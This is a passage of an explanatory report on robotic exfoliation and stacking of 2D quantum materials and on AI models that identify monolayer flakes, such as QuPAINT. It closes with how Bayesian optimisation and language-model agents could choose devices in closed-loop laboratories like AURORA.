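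Slower peeling tended to leave more useful monolayers, but speed explained at most about a tenth of the variation. Speed had no clear effect on flake size, unlike in Kobayashi's experiment. The two machines peeled at different angles, which could explain the difference. The eXfoliator study was also unbalanced, with 21 of the 33 wafers made at room temperature and only one at each speed at the highest temperature, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

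Courtney and colleagues concluded that tape loading, humidity and contamination on the wafer mattered about as much as the settings they controlled. They inferred this from the scatter in their results, without measuring humidity or contamination, and suspected the tape most. The eXfoliator could load its own tape, but so inefficiently that the researchers went back to loading it by hand. The robot therefore repeated its steps precisely, but the starting material was different every time.

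Davari and colleagues read the same work more favourably, as evidence that controlling the speed can improve both yield and consistency. Kobayashi's results support the claim about yield better than the eXfoliator's do. Courtney and colleagues say they would need many more wafers, or a more repeatable way to load the tape, to show that their machine beats peeling by hand. They think it may mainly help beginners, who could match an experienced person's output without months of practice.

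Heating the wafer to 65°C gave more useful monolayers for a given amount of graphite, but heat and slow peeling also left more glue, which gets in the way of the stamp the next robot uses. The researchers settled on peeling at room temperature and 100 micrometres per second, although this did not produce the most flakes.

Other machines automate more of the work around the peel. *Autonomous robotic mechanical exfoliation of two-dimensional semiconductors combined with Bayesian optimization* (2024) describes a system with three robotic arms. One folds the tape, and another uses a stamp to move flakes from the tape to a silicon chip. The third carries the chips, holding them with a flow of air without touching the surface. A person still places the first crystals on the tape. Davari and colleagues found no peeling machine that adjusted its settings during a peel in response to the flake's behavior.

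Some groups replace the tape with a gold film, which sticks to a single layer of many 2D materials more strongly than the layers stick to one another. This can produce monolayers as large as the original crystal. But one group found that its gold no longer worked if it had been in air for more than six minutes, so a robot would need a fresh surface for nearly every peel. Removing the gold often requires chemical etching, which is another step to automate.

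### Three approaches to robotic stacking

Masubuchi and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo and Japan's National Institute for Materials Science, built the first of the major stacking robots, the 2D Materials Manufacturing System (2DMMS). It works in a glovebox, a sealed chamber with gloves built into the wall. The chamber is filled with inert gas to protect crystals that air would damage.

An automated microscope first catalogues the flakes. A person then chooses flakes from the catalogue and designs the stack on a screen. A robotic arm brings each chip to the stamp, holding the chip on a stream of nitrogen so that nothing touches the flakes.

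A flake is hard to find again under the stamp because it may be 10 micrometres wide on a chip 10 millimetres wide. The software uses the random pattern of flakes as a map, because printing metal markers on the chip would contaminate its surface. It compares the edges in the current view with stored images, works out which part of the chip is in view and moves to the target.

This brings the flake to within about 10 micrometres of the right place. A person must confirm the position before each pickup and can correct it on the screen, which improves the accuracy to about 1 micrometre and 1 degree. The group used this method to build a stack of 29 flakes, alternating graphite and boron nitride, with less than six hours of human work.

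The 2DMMS does not peel crystals. The researchers peeled them by hand outside the glovebox, and took the finished stack out to put it on its final chip. To protect an air-sensitive crystal throughout, they would have to do both steps inside the glovebox.

Brookhaven National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory in New York State, planned to cover more of the process with its Quantum Material Press, or QPress. The design includes vacuum storage for samples and robots to carry them between an exfoliator, a cataloguer and a stacker. According to *Revisiting 2D materials fabrication with a fully mechanized platform*, by Park, Jang and colleagues, the exfoliator runs tape over rollers and controls the pressing and peeling separately. The stacker moves the chip along three axes. It can also move the stamp along three axes and rotate it around three.

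Tilting the stamp helps with alignment and also lets the robot repeat a carefully tuned pressing motion that squeezes contamination out from between the layers. Brookhaven National Laboratory reports that researchers have cleared trapped plastic from graphene this way, using the stacker's control of heat and pressure.

The QPress machines are further along than the connections between them. The exfoliator is fully operational in an argon glovebox and open to proposals from outside users, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Automated 2D material exfoliator*. When the exfoliator was still a prototype, the laboratory expected a fully integrated system within three years, according to its announcement, *Building a Printing Press for New Quantum Materials*. But in August 2026 Davari and colleagues wrote that people still had to move samples between the instruments. Visiting scientists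 have also had to build their own stacks from flakes staff had prepared a day or two earlier, according to TBR News Media's *BNL’s Suji Park creates 2D nanotechnology efficiencies at the QPress*.

Mannix and Ye, with colleagues at the University of Chicago and elsewhere, introduced their Vacuum Assembly Robot in *Robotic four-dimensional pixel assembly of van der Waals solids* (2022). It avoids peeling and searching by starting with 2D films grown across a whole wafer. The group cuts each film into regular pieces, called pixels, with a patterned template that sticks to the unwanted areas and strips them away without touching the pixels. The pixels sit on a grid, so the robot can calculate where each one is.

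The robot works in a vacuum, which reduces contamination and keeps the materials from oxidizing. It picks up pixels at 145°C and releases the stack at 175°C. It has stacked up to 80 layers of molybdenum disulfide without an operator, at about 30 layers an hour. Afterwards someone has to wash off the plastic with a solvent outside the vacuum chamber.

Most of the grown films that Mannix and Ye used were polycrystalline, or made of many small crystals pointing in different directions, so the twist between two stacked layers was random. To control the twist, the group had to pick up several pieces of one larger crystal of tungsten disulfide. The robot can also stack peeled flakes, but these are not arranged in a regular grid, so the robot loses much of its advantage.

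### Newer machines and the twist angle

*Qumus*, from a team led by Princeton University, describes a single workstation that both peels and stacks crystals. The workstation has a motorized tape feed, a microscope, a stacking stage and two robotic arms that carry chips between them. When someone asked for a graphene transistor, the system peeled and found boron nitride flakes, picked one up, used it to pick up a graphene flake and placed both on metal contacts. The graphene was already in storage, and people had supplied the chip with the contacts in place.

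This stack was much simpler than the 29-flake one, with only two flakes and no requested twist angle. The machine also works in ordinary air, and the team calls moving it into a glovebox a critical next step. Still, it can both peel crystals and move the samples without human help. Davari and colleagues point out that, among the older systems, the 2DMMS cannot peel and QPress needs people to carry the samples.

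A robot from Shanxi University and other Chinese institutions addressed the twist angle more directly. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-driven robotic system for two-dimensional hetero-assemblies*, used it to make 100 stacks of twisted graphene between sheets of boron nitride. Before the robot began stacking, they peeled the flakes and cut the graphene with a laser. The robot then tracked the rings of light that form where the curved stamp meets the chip, and adjusted the stamp's height and the temperature to keep the edge of the contact area moving at a steady half a micrometre per second.

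The robot can set its rotation stage to within 0.01 degrees. Li and colleagues measured the edges of the flakes in microscope images and found that 52.4 per cent of the stacks were within 0.1 degrees of the target. But when they measured the moiré pattern itself in a smaller group of stacks, aimed at 1.1 degrees, the typical error was about half a degree either way. They excluded stacks with very uneven or undetectable patterns, so the error may have been larger with those included.

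Much of this error must arise after the stage turns, because the layers can slip against each other. One stack had a twist of about 1.3 degrees before the robot added the final sheet of boron nitride. Electrical measurements on the finished device gave 1.1 degrees, close to the magic angle, and it became superconducting at around 1 kelvin. Li and colleagues present this as confirmation of the robot's "high reliability and precision". The device shows that a robot-made stack can superconduct, but it apparently reached the right angle partly through an accidental rotation.

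Mannix and Ye had better results with tungsten disulfide. In a four-layer stack, all three twists were close to 4.2 degrees, with a spread of 0.2 degrees. They measured the angles by electron diffraction, which records the orientation of the crystals, but they reported this result for only a few layers of a material other than graphene. A laboratory that wants magic-angle graphene will probably need to check the angle after stacking, however accurate its motors are.

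| System | Material it stacks | Surroundings | Example of its work | Jobs left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2DMMS | Peeled flakes | Glovebox | 29-flake stack | Peeling, confirming each position, final transfer |
| QPress | Peeled flakes | Glovebox | Stacks with cleaner interfaces | Moving samples between instruments |
| Vacuum Assembly Robot | Mainly pieces of grown film | Vacuum | 80-layer stack | Preparing the films, washing off the plastic |
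| Li and colleagues | Peeled, laser-cut flakes | Air | 100 twisted graphene stacks | Preparing the flakes, adding electrical contacts |
| *Qumus* | Peeled flakes | Air | Graphene transistor | Supplying crystals and chips with contacts |

### MonArk's own machines

MonArk calls its pipelines the 2D Quantum Materials Pipelines, or 2D-QMaPs. In his 2024 talk, Borys reported that they significantly sped up peeling, stacking and identifying single layers, though his abstract gives no figures for yield, stack size or twist angle. MonArk ultimately wanted to connect the pipelines to its device-making tools in an "end-to-end assembly line".

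The roll-to-roll system at Arkansas could supply the exfoliator with fresh tape so that no one has to mount each strip. The Arkansas Research Alliance does not say whether the system also loads crystals onto the tape, which Courtney and colleagues had to do by hand.

The laboratory also has tools for turning a stack into a device and testing it. One fits in a glovebox and uses a hot tip to evaporate a coating, drawing circuit patterns as fine as 50 nanometres. Another is a refrigerator that cools to a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and has 100 lines for steady electrical signals and eight for radio-frequency ones. These tools cover the later stages of AURORA's planned sequence, but a robot may not be able to move a sample through them.

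Outside researchers can already have devices made to their own designs. *2D Materials-based Quantum Device Fabrication Processes at the MonArk NSF Quantum Foundry*, by Davari Dolatabadi, Goss and colleagues, lists services from growing the bulk crystal to packaging the finished device. Robots peel, catalogue and stack the crystals in linked gloveboxes, so a sample can move between processes without meeting the air. Having separate boxes may also help because the solvents that remove plastic put a strain on the materials that absorb oxygen and moisture from a glovebox's gas. A laboratory can keep these dirtier jobs away from the stacking.

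The example projects include graphene devices in which electrons move unusually freely, and devices that combine a semiconductor with a superconductor. So MonArk makes working devices for other people, but it is unclear from its descriptions how much of each device the robots built and how much the staff built by hand.

The complete pipeline seems to be less advanced than the individual robots. Montana State University's *MonArk Quantum Foundry Tools* describes the 2D-QMaPs as "in development" and uses the future tense for what they will do, though the list is undated and may be out of date. Stronger evidence is that Davari and colleagues, who work at MonArk, left its pipelines out of their August 2026 table of reported peeling and stacking systems, perhaps because MonArk had not yet published enough about the pipelines' performance for a comparison.

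Davari and colleagues recommend that new instruments have programmable controls, let robotic arms exchange samples, and be able to process hundreds of samples unattended. AURORA will need at least the first two to work as planned, because remote users cannot move chips from the microscope to the stacker themselves.

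## How does AI recognise a flake one layer thick?

Even a single layer of atoms slightly changes the colour of the chip underneath it, so software can estimate a flake's thickness from an ordinary microscope image. This is difficult because the lamp, the camera and the chip's coating also affect the colour, often by more than one extra layer does. Luu's group at Arkansas has worked on this problem for several years with Churchill and, later, Borys. Its latest model, QuPAINT, does much better than earlier ones on the group's own test, but it still gets many monolayers wrong.

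### Why thickness shows as colour

Researchers usually look for flakes on a silicon chip coated with a thin, transparent layer of silicon dioxide. Some of the microscope's white light reflects from the top of the flake, and some from each boundary below it. The reflected waves strengthen each other at some wavelengths and partly cancel at others, which gives the surface a colour. This effect, called thin-film interference, also produces the colours of oil on water.

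How much light a boundary reflects depends on the refractive index, n, of the material on each side, a measure of how much the material slows light. For light arriving head-on, the reflection coefficient is

r = (n₁ − n₂)/(n₁ + n₂)

The boundary reflects a fraction r² of the light's energy. Between air (n = 1) and silicon dioxide (n ≈ 1.46), r is about −0.19, so the boundary reflects about 3.5 per cent of the light. The minus sign means the reflected wave is upside down. For a material that absorbs light, n also has an imaginary part that describes the absorption.

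A layer of thickness d and refractive index n delays the phase of light crossing it by 2πnd/λ, where λ is the wavelength. On a bare chip with 90 nanometres of oxide, light that travels down to the silicon and back covers an extra optical distance of 2 × 1.46 × 90, or about 263 nanometres. That is half the wavelength of green light at 526 nanometres, so the reflections from the oxide surface and the silicon partly cancel at that wavelength, and the chip looks purplish. A graphene monolayer is only about a third of a nanometre thick and adds very little delay, but it absorbs some light. Its effect is easier to see at wavelengths where the bare chip reflects little.

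With 180 nanometres of oxide, the same green light would travel a whole extra wavelength, and the reflections would strengthen each other. An identical flake would therefore look different.

*QuPAINT* (Pandey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) predicts a flake's exact colour by adding up all the reflections at wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres, including light that bounces back and forth inside a layer. It uses the transfer-matrix method, which represents each boundary and each layer by a small matrix and multiplies the matrices. It then weights the reflected spectrum by the lamp's spectrum and by a standard set of sensitivities to red, green and blue.

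They measure how far a flake's colour is from the bare chip's in a system called CIELAB. It has one coordinate for lightness (L), one running from green to red (a) and one from blue to yellow (b). The distance between two colours is

ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²)

Suppose a flake is 3 units darker than the chip, 2 units redder and 6 units yellower. Then ΔE = √((−3)² + 2² + 6²) = 7. Real monolayers are about this faint. In QF-Bench, the group's collection of test images, the median ΔE is 8.1 for monolayers and 20.8 for thick flakes.

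People can usually notice a colour difference (ΔE) of 2 or 3 between two plain patches, so a monolayer is often visible to someone looking in the right place. Telling one layer from two is harder, and ΔE alone is not enough, because two quite different colours can be equally far from the chip's colour.

### Measuring thickness directly

Researchers usually check a flake's thickness with atomic force microscopy (AFM), in which a tiny vibrating tip moves over the sample and records its height. AFM can resolve a fraction of a nanometre, but it is slow because a researcher has to move the chip to another instrument, find the flake again, scan it and match the result to the original image.

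*Two-Dimensional Quantum Material Identification via Self-Attention and Soft-labeling in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Bisht and colleagues, 2022) reports that scanning even a small flake took at least 30 minutes. The team collected 131 samples, so the scanning must have taken more than 65 hours. A blunt or broken scanning tip sometimes gave meaningless results, and the tip can also damage the crystal.

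Flakes can also be checked optically. Raman spectroscopy measures how a material shifts the wavelength of laser light, but only at the spot where the laser is focused. Photoluminescence, the light a material emits after absorbing light, can be used to identify monolayers of semiconductors such as molybdenum disulfide, which glow more brightly than thicker flakes. Davari and colleagues note that Brookhaven's QPress includes both techniques, and recommend that future systems combine several kinds of optical data.

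Laboratories that use AI still need these measurements. A model trained on real flakes needs reliable labels, and the laboratory needs some way to check the model's predictions before building a device.

### Why ordinary vision software struggles

The simplest programs look for colours within a fixed range. According to Davari and colleagues, they need few example images and can be about 90 per cent accurate or better, but someone has to recalibrate them for each microscope and material. In one comparison, such a program failed when the image became about 20 per cent darker, while a neural network stayed accurate at less than half the original brightness.

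Neural networks also have trouble telling one-layer flakes from two-layer ones. Most vision models recognise objects by shape, texture and colour, and the two kinds of flake can have the same shape and texture. That leaves colour, which also depends on the lamp, focus, camera, oxide thickness and white balance. White balance is the correction that makes white objects look white in a photograph, and researchers often adjust it by hand to make flakes stand out.

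Davari and colleagues say that neural networks have an "inherent generalization ability" that makes them insensitive to changes in imaging conditions, but Pandey and colleagues say that models trained in one laboratory generally do not transfer reliably to another. Churchill and Borys co-wrote both papers. The two statements may largely refer to different changes, since a dimmer lamp darkens the flake and the chip together, while a different oxide changes the contrast between them. Davari and colleagues themselves say that models still need to become less sensitive to oxide thickness.

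Monolayers are also rare. Of the 280,526 labelled flakes in QF-Bench, which covers eight materials, only 2,546 (about 0.9 per cent) are monolayers. Nearly 98 per cent are thick (five layers or more). A model trained on images like these has few examples of monolayers to learn from, and can be right most of the time by labelling every flake "thick".

General-purpose AI models can make a different mistake. In one example from Pandey and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave a plausible optical explanation for a monolayer but marked the wrong place. Two conventional detectors did not confidently find any monolayers in the same image. The researchers chose this image to illustrate the problem, so it can't be used to estimate how often these models fail.

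### The group's earlier models

The 2022 model addressed missing labels. People labelling a crowded microscope image overlook some flakes, and training then penalises the model for finding them. Nguyen, Bisht and colleagues had their model compare each unlabelled region with the labelled flakes. If a region was similar enough, the model treated it as a probable flake.

The model was evaluated by average precision (AP), which accounts for both missed flakes and false alarms. The model draws a box around each flake it detects and gives the box a confidence score. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) reaches a set threshold. Lowering the confidence cutoff for accepting a box finds more flakes but usually lets in more false alarms. AP averages the share of accepted boxes that are correct as the cutoff falls, then averages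 the results over overlap thresholds from 50 to 95 per cent.

On images published by Masubuchi's group in Japan, the new method raised AP from 72.4 to 75.7 for graphene and from 50.3 to 55.1 for molybdenum disulfide. But the researchers had to train the model separately for each material and recalibrate for each new oxide thickness. A companion program estimated the thickness of boron nitride with an error of about 4 nanometres, or roughly 12 layers, so it could not have identified a monolayer.

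The next step was to train on simulated flakes, whose thickness is known exactly. *φ-Adapt* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is designed to make real images look more like the simulated ones. One small network estimates and removes the white balance, and another estimates how much light the sample itself reflected. The system then adjusts itself on unlabelled real images to make its predictions more confident.

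For graphene in the Japanese images, the confidence step and the corrections based on optics together raised the accuracy of sorting flakes into monolayer, few-layer and thick from 41.4 to 87.6 per cent. The confidence step alone raised it to 73.5 per cent, so the corrections accounted for less than a third of the gain. On a different group's graphene images, where the model had to tell one, two, three and four layers apart, the best accuracy was only 52 per cent.

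A laboratory also keeps adding new materials, and a neural network trained on a new one tends to get worse at recognising the old ones. In *CLIFF*, Pandey, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on four materials in turn. CLIFF keeps most of the network fixed after the first material, adds a small module for each new one and trains again on up to 100 stored images of each type of flake. After all four, it identified both the material and the thickness category correctly 58.6 per cent of the time, averaged over the materials. A network retrained in the ordinary way scored 22.1 per cent and identified none of the first three materials' flakes correctly.

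The comparison gives CLIFF an advantage, because the ordinary method had no stored images to rehearse with. When the researchers removed rehearsal from a version of CLIFF, its final accuracy on a separate set of images fell from 62.8 to 18.2 per cent. So most of the benefit seems to come from keeping old examples, which any laboratory could do. A revised version of the paper lists AURORA as a funder as well as MonArk.

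### How QuPAINT works

*QuPAINT* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the new model in February, and Pandey and colleagues published an expanded account in September. QuPAINT is a language model that also accepts images. A user gives it a microscope image and a question, such as "How many monolayer flakes are in the image?" It replies in text with the flakes' positions, their thickness categories and some reasons for its answer.

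Its training images come partly from a program called Synthia, which adds simulated flakes to real microscope images:

1. Calculate the colour that a bare chip should have, and compare it with the median colour of the real image. The ratio gives a correction for that microscope. If the chip's red value should be 100 but is 120, for example, the program multiplies the red value of every simulated flake by 1.2.
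2. Find clear areas of the chip, so that new flakes do not land on existing ones.
3. Choose a random outline and thickness, and calculate the flake's colour with the transfer-matrix method.
4. Apply the correction and paste in the flake.

The program places these flakes, so no AFM is needed to determine their positions and thicknesses. An earlier detector called MaskTerial was also trained on simulated flakes, but without the correction for each image, and its simulated monolayers stood out more than real ones do. Synthia's correction scales red, green and blue, which can remove an overall tint but cannot fully reproduce the effect of a lamp with a different spectrum.

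The second part is "physics-informed attention", which tells the model where to look. The software shrinks the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into 1,024 square patches. It takes the median colour of the whole image as the colour of the bare chip, calculates ΔE for each patch and rescales the results to run from 0 to 1. A patch with score α then gets the weight

β = σ(wα + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

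The model learns w and b during training and multiplies its internal description of each patch by β.

Pandey and colleagues say this helps the model focus on faint flakes instead of just on those with the strongest contrast. If w is positive, a thick flake always gets at least as much weight as a faint one, but the weighting can still help by narrowing the gap between them. For example, if the chip scored 0, a monolayer 0.3 and a thick flake 0.8 (invented values), w = 20 and b = −3 would give them weights of 0.05, 0.95 and almost 1. The monolayer would then stand out from the chip nearly as clearly as the thick flake.

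The method assumes that most of the image is bare chip. If thick flakes filled more than half of the image, the median colour would be the colour of the flakes. A flake that covers less than half a patch may also have little effect on that patch's score.

The third part, QMat-Instruct, pairs the images with questions and example answers. In the February version, the explanations in these answers came from fixed templates. For the September version, the researchers gave another AI model, Qwen3-VL, each image with the correct flakes identified and asked it to explain why the monolayers looked like monolayers. They allowed it to describe visible contrast, colour and transparency, but not to name the material or mention AFM.

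QuPAINT learns to reproduce the answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it gives probability pⱼ to the correct token at position j, its loss over an answer of M tokens is

L = −(1/M) Σ log pⱼ

Training reduces this sum. A token that the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to it, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11. The box coordinates are part of the text, so the model learns to locate flakes the same way it learns to describe them. The full models trained on 400,000 samples, 50,000 for each material. The real images all showed chips with 180 nanometres of oxide.

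### How well it finds flakes

The largest model, QuPAINT-8B, scored an average precision of 45.6 for all flakes and 37.3 for monolayers. The group's earlier φ-Adapt scored 30.3 and 24.1 on the same test. These February results are from models trained with template explanations.

| Model | Parameters | AP, all flakes | AP, monolayers | AP, monolayers, at 50 per cent overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
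| MaskTerial | 45 million | 23.8 | 16.8 | 35.5 |
| YOLOv11-x | 57 million | 29.6 | 19.8 | 31.3 |
| φ-Adapt | 91 million | 30.3 | 24.1 | 38.2 |
| QuPAINT-1B | 1.1 billion | 36.9 | 28.0 | 42.9 |
| QuPAINT-4B | 4.7 billion | 42.4 | 34.1 | 50.2 |
| QuPAINT-8B | 8.5 billion | 45.6 | 37.3 | 52.8 |

QuPAINT-8B is more than 90 times the size of φ-Adapt, so some of the improvement may come from its size. Pandey and colleagues partly address this by removing the physics-based parts from QuPAINT-4B. With neither the attention weights nor the descriptions of optical evidence in its training answers, the model had an AP of 28.1 for monolayers. Adding only the attention weights raised this to 30.6, adding only the descriptions raised it to 31.7, and adding both raised it to 34.1.

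The stripped-down model was therefore 4 points ahead of φ-Adapt, and the physics-based parts added another 6, so both the larger model and the optics seem to matter. The descriptions helped slightly more than the attention weights, even though they only change the model's training text.

The monolayer scores may depend mostly on graphene, which accounts for 1,856 of the 2,546 monolayers in QF-Bench. Only 13 are boron nitride, which is very faint on ordinary chips when it is one layer thick. Davari and colleagues describe silicon nitride chip coatings that make these monolayers visible in white light, and a blue filter can increase the contrast further.

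### Better explanations did not find more flakes

To test the new explanations, Pandey and colleagues used a smaller training budget to train two versions of QuPAINT on the same 10,000 images, one with the templates and the other with explanations written for each image. Each version located 29.3 per cent of the flakes it was meant to find, where a match required at least 50 per cent overlap. The version trained on the image-specific explanations was slightly worse at counting, with an average error of 2.77 flakes compared with 2.57, and both usually counted too many.

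The new explanations did make the model's confidence scores more useful. For monolayers, the chance that a correct box scored higher than an incorrect one rose from 82.0 to 84.6 per cent. The explanations were also more varied, as the template version gave the same description for about three quarters of the images, while the new ones were distinct for 81.5 per cent.

It is less clear whether the new descriptions are informative. The median ΔE of the flakes in an image was 20.1 when the model used words such as "faint" or "subtle", and 21.6 when it used words such as "distinct" or "sharp". This difference is statistically significant but very small. Because Qwen3-VL had the right answers when it wrote the training explanations, QuPAINT may have learned to write convincing justifications without using that reasoning to find the flakes. Researchers still need to measure a flake's thickness,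 even when the explanation is good.

The same experiment tested the two versions on tungsten ditelluride, a material missing from their training images. The measure was F1, which combines precision (P, the share of boxes that are correct) with recall (R, the share of flakes found):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Both versions scored 23.0 out of 100, which could come from a precision of 20 per cent and a recall of 27 per cent. The score is low, but the version with the new explanations scored lower on four of the seven materials it had trained on, including 17.9 on molybdenum disulfide. So the model apparently transferred some of what it had learned to the new material.

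The test shows little about how well a model recognises monolayers of a new material, though. More than 99 per cent of the tungsten ditelluride flakes are thick, and only 148 of the 142,612 are monolayers, so a model could miss every monolayer and get almost the same score. The full QuPAINT models would probably do better overall, but their training data included this material, so they could not be tested in the same way.

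### Why other accuracies are close to 100 per cent

Davari and colleagues cite accuracies close to 100 per cent for flake-detection models and 60 to 97 per cent for complete microscope systems. These figures are not directly comparable with QuPAINT's AP of 37.3, because AP and accuracy measure different things. A program that labelled every flake in QF-Bench as thick would be 97.9 per cent accurate at classifying them but would find no monolayers.

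The network in *Deep-Learning-Enabled Fast Optical Identification and Characterization of Two-Dimensional Materials* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2019) scored very differently depending on the measure used. It labelled 96.89 per cent of pixels correctly, but its accuracy averaged 79.78 per cent when each class of material and thickness counted equally. The average overlap between the predicted and true regions was 58.78 per cent. Bare chip is fairly easy to recognise and makes up much of a typical image, so it raises the pixel accuracy more than the other two figures.

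Accuracy is also higher when the model does not have to find the flake. φ-Adapt sorted flakes into thickness categories with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy on the Japanese images, depending on the material. When it had to locate molybdenum disulfide flakes in the same collection, its AP was 34.1.

AP scores are comparable only if the tests are similar. The 2022 model's AP of 75.7 for graphene is far above anything in the QuPAINT table, but that model was trained and tested on one laboratory's images of one material. QF-Bench includes eight materials, several microscopes and several types of chip. QuPAINT has a clear lead on this harder test, although the same researchers created both the model and the test.

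### What the scores mean for a robot

To make twisted graphene, a robot needs only one large graphene flake that it can cut in two, so it does not have to find every monolayer. Courtney and colleagues' peeling machine produced about three flakes of the preferred size per wafer. If the software had a 50 per cent chance of finding each flake, it would find at least one on 87.5 per cent of wafers with three such flakes (1 − 0.5³). QuPAINT-8B may well reach that rate if the robot also accepts lower-confidence detections, because an AP of 52.8 at 50 per cent overlap means that the model found at least about half of the monolayers when those detections were included.

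AP also penalises errors that a robot could correct. If a predicted box is the same size as the true one but shifted sideways by a fifth of its width, the overlap is 67 per cent. That fails the stricter tests that go into AP, but the box is easily good enough to bring the flake into view for a closer look. But a box does not show the flake's outline, which the robot needs to plan a stack. The 2022 model did trace outlines, so another program could supply them.

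False alarms do more harm than missed flakes, because a flake with the wrong number of layers can ruin a device. If each flake the software selects has a 90 per cent chance of being right, all five flakes in a stack will be right only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). The robot can reduce the risk by using only the most confident predictions, so the better confidence scores are useful even though they did not help QuPAINT find more flakes. The most important figure is how often those predictions are right, which AP does not show.

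For now, it may be best for software to narrow the search and for people or instruments to check the results. Han and colleagues' system selected 8 to 9 per cent of its images for a person to inspect, and *CLIFF* also proposes using its model to choose flakes for experts to verify. AFM takes half an hour or more per flake, so it is practical for the five flakes in a stack but not for the thousands on a chip.

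QuPAINT's thickness categories are also too broad for some devices. It groups two, three and four layers together as "few-layer", but physicists who trap electrons in graphene need exactly two. The best all-2D qubit so far has a barrier of two or three layers of boron nitride, and the rate at which electrons tunnel through it falls steeply with each added layer. QF-Bench contains only 111 few-layer flakes of boron nitride, and after identifying a flake as few-layer, the robot would still have to count its layers.

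## Can AI decide which device to make next?

AURORA's planners want AI to choose each new device using low-temperature measurements of earlier ones. The closest systems so far have used AI for narrower jobs, such as finding better settings for a peeling robot or steadying a stamp's movement. People still decide what kind of device to look for, and none of these systems has discovered a new material.

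### From one device to the next

The University of Utah says that the laboratory feeds its cryogenic measurements to "AI models that decide what to build next". With the stages that AURORA plans, the cycle would go roughly like this:

1. Propose: the software picks a stack, specifying the crystals, the number of layers and the twist angles.
2. Make: robots peel, find and stack the flakes, and the laboratory adds electrical contacts.
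3. Measure: a refrigerator cools the device, and instruments record how current flows through it.
4. Update: the software uses the result to revise its predictions for stacks that nobody has made yet.
5. Propose again, using the revised predictions.

The number of possible stacks makes the first step hard. *Qumus* notes that researchers could in principle peel thousands of known layered crystals down to a few atoms thick, but most experiments still use a small set of familiar ones. With only ten crystals, a five-layer stack can have 100,000 different sequences, not counting differences in twist angle. At one stack a day, making them all would take more than 270 years.

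The software also needs a score for each device, because electrical measurements alone do not show whether a device is good. The score could be the highest temperature at which a stack superconducts, for example, but software that searched only for that would pass over a stack with some other interesting behaviour. The software could also misread a broken device. If a contact fails, no current flows, and the software could mistake a good conductor for an insulator.

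The University of Utah has not named the algorithm that will choose the devices or the score it will use. Its accounts of who will be in charge also differ slightly. According to the July announcement, the AI models will decide, but according to the university's *AURORA* page, users will design experiments with AI's help. The laboratory could offer both, letting some users hand over a whole search and others only ask for suggestions.

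AURORA's director has already helped build a much simpler loop. *Build instructions for Closed-loop Spectroscopy Lab*, by Baird and Sparks, describes a teaching kit made of LEDs and a light sensor. The kit demonstrates the main parts of a self-driving laboratory, including sending commands, reading a sensor and using optimisation software. An LED responds almost at once and gives nearly the same light every time, whereas a 2D device takes far longer to make and the next copy may behave differently.

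### Choosing with Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a standard way to search when each trial is slow or expensive. It uses a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to predict the score of every option and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. A separate rule then picks the next option to try.

One common rule is to choose the option with the largest expected improvement (EI). This is the average amount by which the option would beat the best score so far, counting any result that falls short as zero. If the possible scores follow a bell curve,

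EI = (μ − f)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − f)/σ

Here μ is the predicted score, σ is its uncertainty (a standard deviation) and f is the best score so far. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z, which equals the chance of beating the best score.

Suppose the best device so far has scored 10, and the laboratory can make one of two new ones. The model predicts a score of 11 for option A, with an uncertainty of 1, and 9 for option B, with an uncertainty of 4.

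- For A, z = 1, so EI = (1 × 0.841) + (1 × 0.242) ≈ 1.08.
- For B, z = −0.25, so EI = (−1 × 0.401) + (4 × 0.387) ≈ 1.15.

The software therefore tries B, although its predicted score is lower than both A's and the best so far, 10. A has an 84 per cent chance of beating 10, but when it does, the average margin is only about 1.3. B has a 40 per cent chance, with an average margin of about 2.9. If B's uncertainty were 3 instead of 4, its expected improvement would fall to 0.76 and the software would choose A. The method therefore depends on good estimates of uncertainty as well as good predictions.

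Now suppose the laboratory makes B and it scores 14. The model should not raise its prediction all the way to 14, because another copy of B might score differently. If s is the standard deviation between copies, the prediction moves a fraction w of the way towards the result:

w = σ²/(σ² + s²)

If s is 2, then w is 0.8. The prediction for B rises from 9 to 13, and its uncertainty falls from 4 to about 1.8. The result also changes the predictions for similar stacks, including ones that nobody has made. Suppose a third option, C, started with the same prediction and uncertainty as B, and the model assigns their scores a correlation of 0.5. The prediction for C then rises half as far, from 9 to 11.

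The same calculation shows why AURORA needs reproducible devices. If copies varied four times as much, with an s of 8, w would be 0.2 and the prediction for B would rise only to 10. The laboratory would have to make 16 copies and average their scores to learn as much as it did from one copy when s was 2. Large variations also make it more likely that the "best so far" score came from a lucky copy, and a score that is too high makes every other option look less worthwhile.

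The software may also have to choose several devices at once, because cooling the refrigerator separately for each one would waste time. The 100 steady-signal lines in Arkansas's refrigerator would be enough for four devices with 24 contacts each. But the four options with the highest expected improvement might be nearly identical. One remedy is to choose the first device, assume its result matches the prediction, and choose the second on that basis.

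Researchers have already used Bayesian optimisation to choose how a three-armed robot peels crystals, as described in *Autonomous robotic mechanical exfoliation of two-dimensional semiconductors combined with Bayesian optimization*. After each trial, the software used expected improvement to choose the next peeling settings. It had found its best settings by the 23rd of 30 trials.

That result alone does not show that the method beat random search. In 30 random trials, the best is equally likely to come at any point, so there is a 77 per cent chance of finding it by the 23rd. The researchers compared their method with random search only in a simulation. Running both methods several times on the real robot would be a stronger test.

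### Qumus and the search for a large flake

Qumus uses language models to choose experiments, rather than an explicit formula such as expected improvement. A lead agent (a language model with its own instructions and tools) receives a request in ordinary English, plans the steps and passes them to other agents. One looks up earlier experiments and published research, another checks which materials are in stock, a third designs the stack, and a fourth runs the robots.

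The researchers wrote the basic operations, such as moving an arm or heating a stage. The AI can't rewrite these operations but can combine them into longer procedures. The software also limits the range of each setting. These restrictions should make the robots more predictable than if a language model wrote every motor command.

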